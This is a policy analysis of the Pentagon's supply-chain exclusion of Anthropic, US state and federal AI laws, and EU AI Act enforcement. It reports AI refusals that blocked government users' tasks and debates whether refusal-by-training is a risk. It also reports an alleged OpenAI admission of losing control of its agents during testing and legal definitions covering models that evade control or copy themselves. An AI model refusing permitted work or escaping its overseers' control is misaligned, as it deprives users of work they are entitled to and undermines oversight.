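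The government's account of the danger also changed during the case. In a memorandum of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it had no such access, and argued instead that the company might hide something harmful in a future version. Judge Lin answered that the department tests each new model and decides when to install it. Many software vendors could try to tamper with an update, so only the government's lack of "trust" in Anthropic set it apart, and the government attributed that partly to the company's statements in the press.

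Hegseth had also skipped steps that the law required. He had to explain to Congress why less intrusive measures would not work, but his letters to the committees did not discuss this. The department's regulations call for its under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract. The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic.

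On the constitutional claims, Judge Lin found that the measures punished Anthropic for protected speech and denied it a fair chance to respond in advance. She rejected only the separation-of-powers claim, because Anthropic had not shown that the president clearly lacked constitutional authority to order every agency to stop using a supplier. A similar order might therefore survive if it were given for a legitimate reason and with proper process.

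Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit, applied a broader statute, Section 4713. It covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage a product, maliciously add functions to it, take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it, so as to disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" how it works. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" must mean something hostile, like the words before it. Katsas disagreed, holding that Anthropic manipulates Claude's function by deliberately training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever the reason. RedState reports that he accepted the company acted with "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant under this statute.

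The majority also relied on past problems, noting that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks, and that the dispute over the overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Judge Lin's order makes both concerns look weaker. One refusal involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The dispute over the operation consisted of one executive's question, and Michael identified no attempt by Anthropic to stop the use. Still, a military planner could reasonably worry about a model that sometimes refuses orders, even if every refusal so far has been minor.

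Katsas accepted that his ruling and Judge Lin's were compatible on the statutes, since Congress had worded them differently. The two rulings are harder to reconcile on why the government acted. According to an article in the National Law Review, the majority saw no link between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion, because the department had tolerated that advocacy for years and kept trying to do business with the company. Judge Lin drew the opposite conclusion from much the same history. The department had also tolerated the two restrictions for years, and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the argument became public.

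The courts differed partly because they were reviewing different things. Judge Lin considered the social media posts attacking Anthropic's "arrogance" and "ideology", and a boycott that went far beyond defense work, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower procurement decision. But the government's two explanations are also in tension. Signing would have solved the problem if the government excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, but not if it feared that Anthropic would secretly tamper with a future model. In San Francisco, the government said that this fear existed regardless of its contractual rights. Judge Lin took that as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped the measures by agreeing.

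The two rulings also differ on what kind of limit the restrictions are. Judge Lin treated them as use limits that existed only on paper, while Katsas focused on Claude's training, which creates behavior limits. Because Anthropic "was willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", he wrote, the department could reasonably fear that a critical defense system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. A developer that sells to the military usually cannot see whether the customer is obeying a limit in a contract. It can train the model to refuse, which works even if the customer is dishonest, but if Katsas's reasoning stands, this gives the government grounds to exclude the developer.

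### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

At the hearing in May, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson said she saw no malice in anything Anthropic had done, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Her dissent applies a common rule of interpretation, that a general phrase at the end of a list covers only things similar to the specific ones before it. She argued that "otherwise manipulate", which follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", should mean subversive or deceptive manipulation. On the majority's reading, a contractor that openly enforces a lawful restriction in good faith may have to choose between meeting the secretary's demands and being labeled a national security threat. She did not believe Congress intended this.

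The main weakness of the majority's reading is its breadth. The National Law Review article gives the example of a company that can cut off access to its online software if a customer does not pay. That company could "deny" the government the use of a product, so it might count as a supply chain risk. The same reasoning would apply to nearly every AI developer, since they train their models to refuse some requests. Section 4713 also requires the head of the agency to find that an exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But the D.C. Circuit deferred heavily to Hegseth on both points, so these safeguards may do little to restrain a determined official.

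On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, either by the same three judges or by the full court ("en banc"). According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic argues that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach any government contractor. It also argues that the majority let Hegseth bypass the required notice, departed from the court's own precedents on due process and ignored direct evidence of retaliation. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, supports the argument about the law's purpose. He objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when the congressional record points to different threats.

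The government responded to the petition for rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question important enough for the full court, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. That argument is hard to accept, because the ruling lets agencies exclude domestic suppliers over their usage terms. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. The court had not announced a decision on the petition by early December.

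For now, the Section 4713 exclusion is in force and Judge Lin's permanent injunction blocks the other measures. Anthropic can sell to civilian agencies and defense contractors, but contractors may not use Claude in their work for the department. The National Law Review article points out that the boundary is unclear. Nobody has settled whether a contractor breaks the rule if its accounting software runs on Claude, and some firms may drop Anthropic entirely to be safe. The exclusion could therefore have some of the effect of the boycott that Judge Lin struck down.

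Michael was still calling Anthropic a supply chain risk on 20 November, the day after its shares began trading. Freedom Bunker quotes his complaint on CNBC that Anthropic's terms rule out weapons development and battlefield management. RedState reports that Anthropic does allow Claude to be used in weapons development, and the terms over which negotiations broke down were much narrower than Michael suggested.

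### Who should draw the line

Judge Lin ruled on how the US government may punish a supplier, and the D.C. Circuit on when it may exclude one. Neither court decided whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, and both left the department free to buy from another supplier. Even if Anthropic had won in both courts, its two restrictions would have bound the department only if the department chose to keep using Claude on those terms.

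Under an "all lawful uses" contract, the only limits are those in the law. Some are substantial, such as the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches, but others leave wide gaps. Government agencies have bought Americans' location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI makes it far easier to combine such records into a picture of someone's life. On weapons, a 2023 department directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not ban autonomous weapons, and the department can rewrite it.

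The first argument for letting the firm decide is freedom of contract. Anthropic may decline to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe, and the government may decline to buy. Voters keep full control of military policy because the department can buy elsewhere. The second argument is that the developer knows things about its product that the customer does not, much like a manufacturer that refuses to certify an engine for a certain altitude. In a January email, Amodei told Michael that the proposed restrictions came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from doubts about the department's expertise.

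This argument works best for the technical half of Anthropic's case, which concerns the model's reliability. A restriction on those grounds should lapse when the model improves. The other half rests on the inadequacy of surveillance law, which a better model would not fix. A company has no democratic mandate to set limits on that basis, and another supplier might use the same freedom to impose limits that Anthropic's supporters would hate. Freedom of contract also gives the public little protection, because the restriction covers only one company's product and a rival can take the business within hours.

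The department argues that it, not a private company, must decide which functions are safe for its AI tools, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. Officers need to know before an operation that their equipment will work. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. If that is accurate, a commander facing an incoming attack might have had to wait for an executive to answer. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, makes a similar argument. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and refuse its business, but objects to a supplier of critical systems keeping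 control over lawful military uses. Unlike Anthropic's executives, the president and the secretary answer to voters and to Congress.

This is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a much weaker reason to stop contractors from using Claude for the department's paperwork, where no commander is waiting for an answer. Under an "all lawful uses" standard, the department would also interpret the limits on its own conduct, often in secret. That standard is reassuring only if the law covers the use in question and someone outside the department can check that the department is obeying it. A supplier that cannot see the prompts is no better able to check, but its restriction would have given officials a clear rule that did not depend on their own lawyers' reading of the law.

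Congress could ban a use of AI for every agency and supplier, which neither party to the contract can do. The department could not then escape the limit by changing vendors, and a company would no longer have to risk billions of dollars to defend a restriction that the public might want. The Constitution gives Congress power to make rules for the armed forces and to control their funding. Its armed services and intelligence committees can examine classified programs that no vendor will see.

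Congress has to act, however, and it is slow even when members agree. Senators have proposed a bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers, but it would not ban either use. A statute would also have to define mass surveillance without outlawing ordinary intelligence work, and define autonomous warfare in a way that accounts for missile defenses that must react faster than a person can. Anthropic and the department failed to agree on such wording in three months of emails, even though they had only one model to consider. In the meantime, the courts had to settle the dispute with statutes that Congress passed in 2010 and 2018, when it was worried mainly about sabotage.

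## State and federal legislation in the United States

A statute binds everyone within its scope, whether or not they agreed to it. The legislature defines a duty, names someone to enforce it and sets a penalty. Only another statute can repeal the rule, and only a court can strike it down. President Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI by signing another order, but he could not have revoked an act of Congress that way. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, arguing that a careful developer loses ground to its rivals. Legislation addresses that problem because the rivals have to obey the same rule.

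Legislatures can use this power without prohibiting anything. The two best-known state laws on frontier models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, mainly require developers to disclose information and follow safety frameworks they write themselves, and neither law bans any models or uses of them.

### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The act, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Some duties apply to every developer of such a model, but most apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

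A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and report serious incidents.

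Under SB 53, the developer decides which capabilities count as dangerous and what it will do if a model has them. The statute lists the topics a framework must address but sets no minimum safety standard. A developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If Anthropic's promise to pause had been part of an SB 53 framework, Anthropic could still have dropped it in this way in February 2026.

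SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. It also prohibits them from retaliating against employees who report such risks. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so the law does little to prevent the military uses that Anthropic tried to restrict by contract.

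Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and violations include a developer's failure to follow its own framework, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Even $10 million would be small for a large developer. In the earlier example, a developer stood to gain $300 million from breaching a limit. A single $1 million penalty would not deter it even if the state were certain to win, and the attorney general would have to prove more than 300 violations to make the breach a net loss. The developer would probably worry more about bad publicity and demands for internal documents.

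California does not appear to have collected any penalty under SB 53 yet. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, but under older laws. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, misled the public about its safeguards, and admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger safeguards. No court has ruled on the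 claims.

If the policies were part of OpenAI's published framework, breaking them would also violate SB 53. Bonta may have preferred the older laws because of what a court can order under them. He seeks a penalty of only $2,500 per violation from each defendant, but he also wants injunctions and the surrender of any profits from the misconduct. Those laws also don't require him to show that the attack came close to causing 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

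### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature at first passed a bill closer to a red line. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as passed in June 2025, prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to change it. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amending law, published as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the original provisions, including the prohibition, and replaced them with ones modelled on SB 53.

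In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Both states ended up with disclosure laws after their governors rejected a general prohibition.

Hochul had a point about specificity, because a developer cannot be sure what risk a court will later consider unreasonable, especially when experts disagree about the danger. But American courts have applied a standard of reasonable care to cars, drugs and surgery for generations, and companies in those fields still do business. A legislature could also have kept the prohibition and asked an agency to specify which test results would count as a violation.

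The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet. It uses the same computing threshold as SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the $500 million revenue threshold is also the same. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the original figures. Hochul pressed for lower penalties, according to the New York Law Journal (2025).

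New York went further than California in setting up a regulator. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the act, including further reporting and publication requirements. Large developers must file disclosure statements every two years and pay fees that fund the office responsible. The bill as introduced also included a duty to hire outside auditors, but this was removed before the governor's negotiations.

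### State bans on particular uses

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, bans anyone from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for paperwork but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with their clients. The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation investigates complaints and can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation.

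That is a hundredth of the maximum under SB 53, yet this law is easier to enforce. A company selling AI therapy has to advertise it, so an official can find a breach with a web search, without understanding the model or seeing test results. The department also has long experience of stopping people from practising without a licence. Slingshot AI, a start-up, blocked Illinois users from its therapy app, Ash, and complained that the law banned its specialised product while leaving general chatbots free to cause harm. That gap is a real weakness, because many people confide in general chatbots not marketed as therapists, and it is doubtful whether the ban covers those conversations.

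Texas bans several uses of AI under its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026. State bodies may not use AI for social scoring, and nobody may develop or deploy a system with the aim of encouraging people to harm themselves or commit crimes. The second ban depends on intent, so a developer whose chatbot encourages a user to self-harm because it was badly trained has probably not violated the ban. The attorney general must give an offender 60 days to fix the problem before suing.

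| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI therapy ban (Illinois) | Responsible AI Governance Act (Texas) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Anyone offering therapy, including licensed therapists | Developers, deployers and state bodies |
| Main requirement | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Do not provide therapy by AI | Do not use AI for listed purposes |
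| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; Department of Financial Services writes rules | Department of Financial and Professional Regulation | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $10,000 per violation | $200,000 per violation that the offender cannot fix, with daily penalties for continuing ones |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 | January 2026 |

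The California Attorney General's department says it is ready to enforce new state laws on companion chatbots for children and on toys containing chatbots once those laws take effect (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

### What Congress has enacted

Congress has banned very little AI activity. The clearest ban is in the Take It Down Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Offenders can go to prison, and online platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The harm is easy to recognise, and there is a victim who can complain.

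On military AI, Congress legislates mainly through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual statute that sets defence policy. The act for fiscal year 2025 states that it is US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that humans must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The provision does not ban any particular system or set a penalty. A stricter 2023 bill, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, which Congress has not passed, would have barred federal spending on any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control.

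The defence acts address other autonomous weapons through reporting requirements. Under the 2024 act, the department must tell the armed services committees within 30 days if it changes its directive on autonomy in weapons, which calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force. The 2025 act requires regular reports on the autonomous weapons the department approves and deploys. Congress can therefore find out if the department loosens the directive, but would have to pass another law to reverse the change.

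After the department's dispute with Anthropic, Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act in March 2026. It would turn Anthropic's two contract terms into law and forbid using AI to launch nuclear weapons. An older proposal, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, would stop intelligence and law enforcement agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The House passed it 219 to 199 in 2024, but the Senate never voted on it.

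Even if such limits passed, they would be hard to enforce against the military. A fine has little effect when one part of the government pays it to another, and people under secret surveillance rarely know they have grounds to sue. Congress would depend on inspectors, classified briefings and its control of spending. A ban on spending has some force because officials who knowingly spend money without authority can face prosecution under the Antideficiency Act, though apparently none ever has.

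### The bills of 2026

Most of this year's civilian bills have not reached a floor vote. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported in September that eleven bills had cleared the House Science Committee in July and that none had reached the House floor. They came from a 269-page draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. If they had filed it as a single bill, up to eight committees would have had to consider it.

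The FRONTIER Act, the part of their package aimed at catastrophic risk, went to a different committee. It would require developers of frontier models to write plans for severe risks and submit to review by independent organisations. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), a new under secretary of commerce would license these reviewers. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a company that refused to comply could face civil or criminal penalties. Unlike SB 53, the bill would let an official stop a developer even if it had followed its own framework.

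On 16 September, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, tried to pass the AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent. Either house of Congress can use this procedure to pass a bill without the usual debate and vote, but it fails if any member objects. The bill would require every advanced AI model sold in the United States to have a kill switch under the developer's control. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead. Kennedy rejected the proposal as another delay.

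On 29 September, the day of the White House accord, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia sought consent for the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, co-sponsored by fellow Democrats Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have to give the board access to each new frontier model at least 45 days before release. They would also need safety plans and would have to report incidents.

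Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and warned against legislating hastily or without both parties. Cruz was working on a catastrophic-risk bill of his own with the Republican leader, John Thune, and a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar.

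One senator out of 100 can block unanimous consent, so the objection is little evidence of how the Senate would have voted. Warner told the Senate that he had not spoken to any member of either party who thought action was unnecessary. At least one Republican, Josh Hawley, supports mandatory testing before release. But it is much harder to agree on who gets the power than on the need to act, and who gets the power was Cruz's main complaint. Warner said afterwards that he would keep pushing the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

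### Plans for January 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms and take control in January. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports that Trahan plans legislation requiring independent experts to test leading models against safety standards. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to replace Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee, has proposed having the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal science agency, set enforceable standards, and requiring independent audits before release. The White House accord leaves similar audits voluntary.

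Trahan is also drafting the CLAIM Act. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* explains that the bill would make developers liable when an AI system causes harm through conduct that would be unlawful for a person. If a system breached a behaviour limit such as "do not break into computers", the victim could sue the developer without having to prove that any employee intended the break-in. The bill would help less if a model copied itself but harmed nobody.

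President Trump can veto any of these bills, and has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each house, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Before a bill reaches him, it usually needs 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Democrats also disagree among themselves, and their proposals range from setting technical standards to giving AI companies federal charters like those held by banks.

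They could instead attach AI provisions to a bill that must pass every year, such as the defence authorisation or a spending bill. Trump would then have to accept the provisions or veto the whole bill. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that the chance of legislation is "much higher than people anticipate", partly because a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition. That is plausible, but limits meant to prevent a disaster would come too late if Congress passed them only after one.

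Congressional committees can hold hearings without the president's approval. From January, Democratic committee chairs can subpoena AI executives and make them testify under oath. They have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. The companies can ignore that request for now. A subpoena would be harder to ignore, and lying in response to one would be a crime even without an AI law.

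### The case for and against limits in statute

The best argument for putting limits in statute is that voters can remove legislators who choose badly, but they cannot remove Anthropic's board. That matters because whether to allow AI therapy or autonomous weapons is a choice about what risks a society will accept. Schatz made a related point when he asked the Senate whether companies heading for the biggest stock market listings in history would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price.

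Statutes are also durable, because the gridlock that makes them hard to pass makes them hard to repeal. But gridlock doesn't ensure that they are enforced. Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, so a future attorney general who disliked the law could decline to enforce it without the legislature's approval. Congress could also preempt it.

Critics of legislation can point to how slowly Congress acts. According to the Associated Press' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), a bipartisan Senate working group published recommendations on AI in 2024 with little follow-up, and a bill on children's online safety has stalled repeatedly. Warner, who has been trying to speed things up, told the Associated Press that Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment". State legislatures are faster. In California, Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53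 a year later, although the second bill required much less.

A law can also become outdated while it remains in force. SB 53 sets its threshold in computing operations because they are easy to measure before training begins, but developers keep finding ways to achieve the same ability with less computing power, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below the threshold. Because the law also has a revenue test, a start-up with billions from investors but no product could train a model above the computing threshold without being required to produce a safety framework. The legislature anticipated some of these problems and required the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from 2027, but the department can only recommend changes for legislators to pass.

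Companies have many chances to lobby while a bill moves through a legislature. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* describes Sam Altman meeting leaders of both parties on Capitol Hill in June 2026 to promote OpenAI's plan for federal oversight. Some of this lobbying favors regulation. Altman's plan included mandatory review of models, and Anthropic supported SB 53. But companies tend to support rules close to what they already do. The penalties in SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both fell by 90% between early versions and the final law, and the RAISE Act also lost its requirement that companies hire auditors. Lobbying may not explain all of these changes, but each one reduced the cost to companies of either complying with the law or violating it.

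A sunset clause, which makes a provision expire unless the legislature renews it, is one way to deal with outdated law. Obernolte and Trahan's draft uses one for its most disputed provision, which would override for three years state laws on how developers build models. A sunset clause makes legislators reconsider a rule they might otherwise forget. It suits a computing threshold much better than a red line, because a permanent prohibition should not lapse when Congress is too busy to renew it. The federal ban on assault weapons expired under a sunset clause in 2004, ten years after Congress passed it.

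A legislature can also keep a law current without an expiry date by delegating to an agency. It writes the prohibition and the penalty into the statute and lets specialists decide which tests a model must pass, so they can update the tests as models change. New York delegates less, since its Department of Financial Services can demand more disclosure but has no prohibition to apply. Warner's board could have set binding technical standards, and Cruz objected to that power. His worry about unaccountable officials is reasonable, but legislators can limit a delegation by defining the harm the agency must prevent, requiring it to publish its reasons and letting companies appeal to a court. If Congress keeps every technical decision, it will have to amend the law each time developers find a new way to train a model.

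## Regulators with statutory powers: the European Union and China

The European Union and China have given regulators the kind of power over AI that Congress is still debating. The EU did so in the AI Act, a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states. China's internet regulator acts under rules it helped write, which are based on broader cybersecurity and data laws.

The EU's AI Act has two enforcement systems. Article 5 bans certain practices involving AI systems (finished products such as ChatGPT), and national authorities do much of the enforcement. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, the trained software on which companies build such products. Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can enforce that chapter, which it does through its AI Office. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by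 the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the new text.

### The ten banned practices

The first eight bans took effect on 2 February 2025. The 2026 amendments added the two on sexual material, which have applied since 2 December 2026.

| Banned practice | Main condition or exception |
|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people into decisions they would not otherwise make | Applies only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely |
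| Exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation | Applies only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely |
| Making realistic sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person | Does not apply if the person has explicitly consented |
| Making child sexual abuse material | National law may provide a defence for those with a right to do so |
| Social scoring | Applies only if the score leads to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated context |
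| Predicting that someone will commit a crime | Applies only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV | None |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses |
| Sorting people by biometric data to infer race, politics, religion or sexual orientation | Labelling of lawfully acquired data; some police work |
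| Live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places | Three permitted purposes, with prior approval |

Only the ban on scraping faces has no condition or exception of its own. The rule on live facial recognition is closer to a licensing scheme than to a red line. Police may use the technology to find a missing person or a victim of abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate a suspect in certain serious crimes. A court or an independent authority must approve each use beforehand. In an emergency, police can start without approval and apply within 24 hours, but they must stop and delete the data if the application is rejected. A member state can also refuse to allow any of these uses.

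The new bans are a response to "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. In January 2026 the Commission had to use a different law, the Digital Services Act, to investigate the social network X after its chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people. Parliament approved the amendments by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*.

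A company breaks the new rules if it markets a system intended for making such material. It also breaks them if it markets a general product without adequate safeguards and ordinary users can predictably and repeatedly get the material from it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the amendments, gives examples of safeguards, such as training a model to refuse and filtering its output. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the system from producing the material or make that sufficiently unlikely. For general products, this is close to a behaviour limit. The standard can rise as safeguards improve, but a company can argue in each case that its safeguards were adequate.

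The ban on using such systems does not cover personal, non-professional activity, which the Act excludes from its definition of a user (a "deployer"). A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home therefore falls under national criminal law, while the company that supplied the app may fall under Article 5.

The amendments also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which permit these systems under conditions such as testing and human oversight. According to the law firm Cooley, the rules for AI used in hiring, education or policing will now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, because the technical standards were not ready. The rules for AI built into products such as toys and medical devices will apply from August 2028. The original bans stayed in force. But some of the postponed rules cover practices that fall just outside the Article 5 bans, such as police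 software that predicts crime from a person's profile combined with other evidence. Neither the ban nor the conditions will apply to this software until December 2027.

### National authorities and their fines

Each member state had to name its authorities and set its penalties by 2 August 2025. Denmark did so on time, but Germany, France and Italy were among the states that missed the deadline. Italy passed its law that September. Germany's cabinet approved a bill naming the Federal Network Agency, the telecoms and energy regulator, only in February 2026. The amending regulation acknowledges delays "at national level" without naming any country. In a state with no authority and no penalties, the bans were still legally binding, and a victim could have relied on them in a civil court, but no official there could fine anyone for breaching them.

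Where an authority exists, anyone who suspects a breach can complain to it. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A single national decision can take effect across the EU. If the authority in one country orders a banned system off the market, it notifies the others, which have 30 days to object. If one objects, the Commission must settle the dispute within 60 days of the original notification. If the Commission upholds the order, every member state must restrict the system too.

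These powers are weaker against public bodies, which are the most likely to break several of the bans. Each member state decides how far its regulators can fine its own police or ministries. In March 2025 Hungary changed its law so that police could use facial recognition to identify people at banned Pride marches. Rights groups argued that this would breach Article 5, but a Hungarian regulator would have had to confront its own government to enforce the article.

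No authority appears to have announced a fine under Article 5 by early December 2026. Older cases under data protection law suggest how such a case might go. Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial recognition database by scraping billions of photographs from the internet, a practice Article 5 now bans. The French, Italian and Greek data protection authorities each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview, which has no office in the EU, argued that EU law did not apply to it and carried on. A fine of 7% of turnover will deter a company that sells to Europeans far more than one with no assets in Europe to seize.

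The 2026 amendments moved part of this work to Brussels by giving the AI Office exclusive authority over most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and over AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office would deal with OpenAI if ChatGPT broke one of the bans, but the German authority would deal with a small German company that built a banned product on OpenAI's model. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can inspect premises and fine a company that will not cooperate up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day. The division is sensible, since a company that makes both model and product holds most of the evidence, and 27 national authorities would struggle to investigate it separately. However, victims have to know how a product was built to work out which authority supervises it.

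### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models imposes duties but no bans. Every provider must document its models, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control, cyberattacks and help with chemical or biological weapons among these risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the most advanced category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

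The chapter contains no rule that a model must never copy itself or break into a computer. But since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had powers to set such a limit for a particular model. It normally starts by requesting documents and information. The request must give a legal basis and a deadline, and an incomplete or misleading answer can bring a fine. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that advises the Office.

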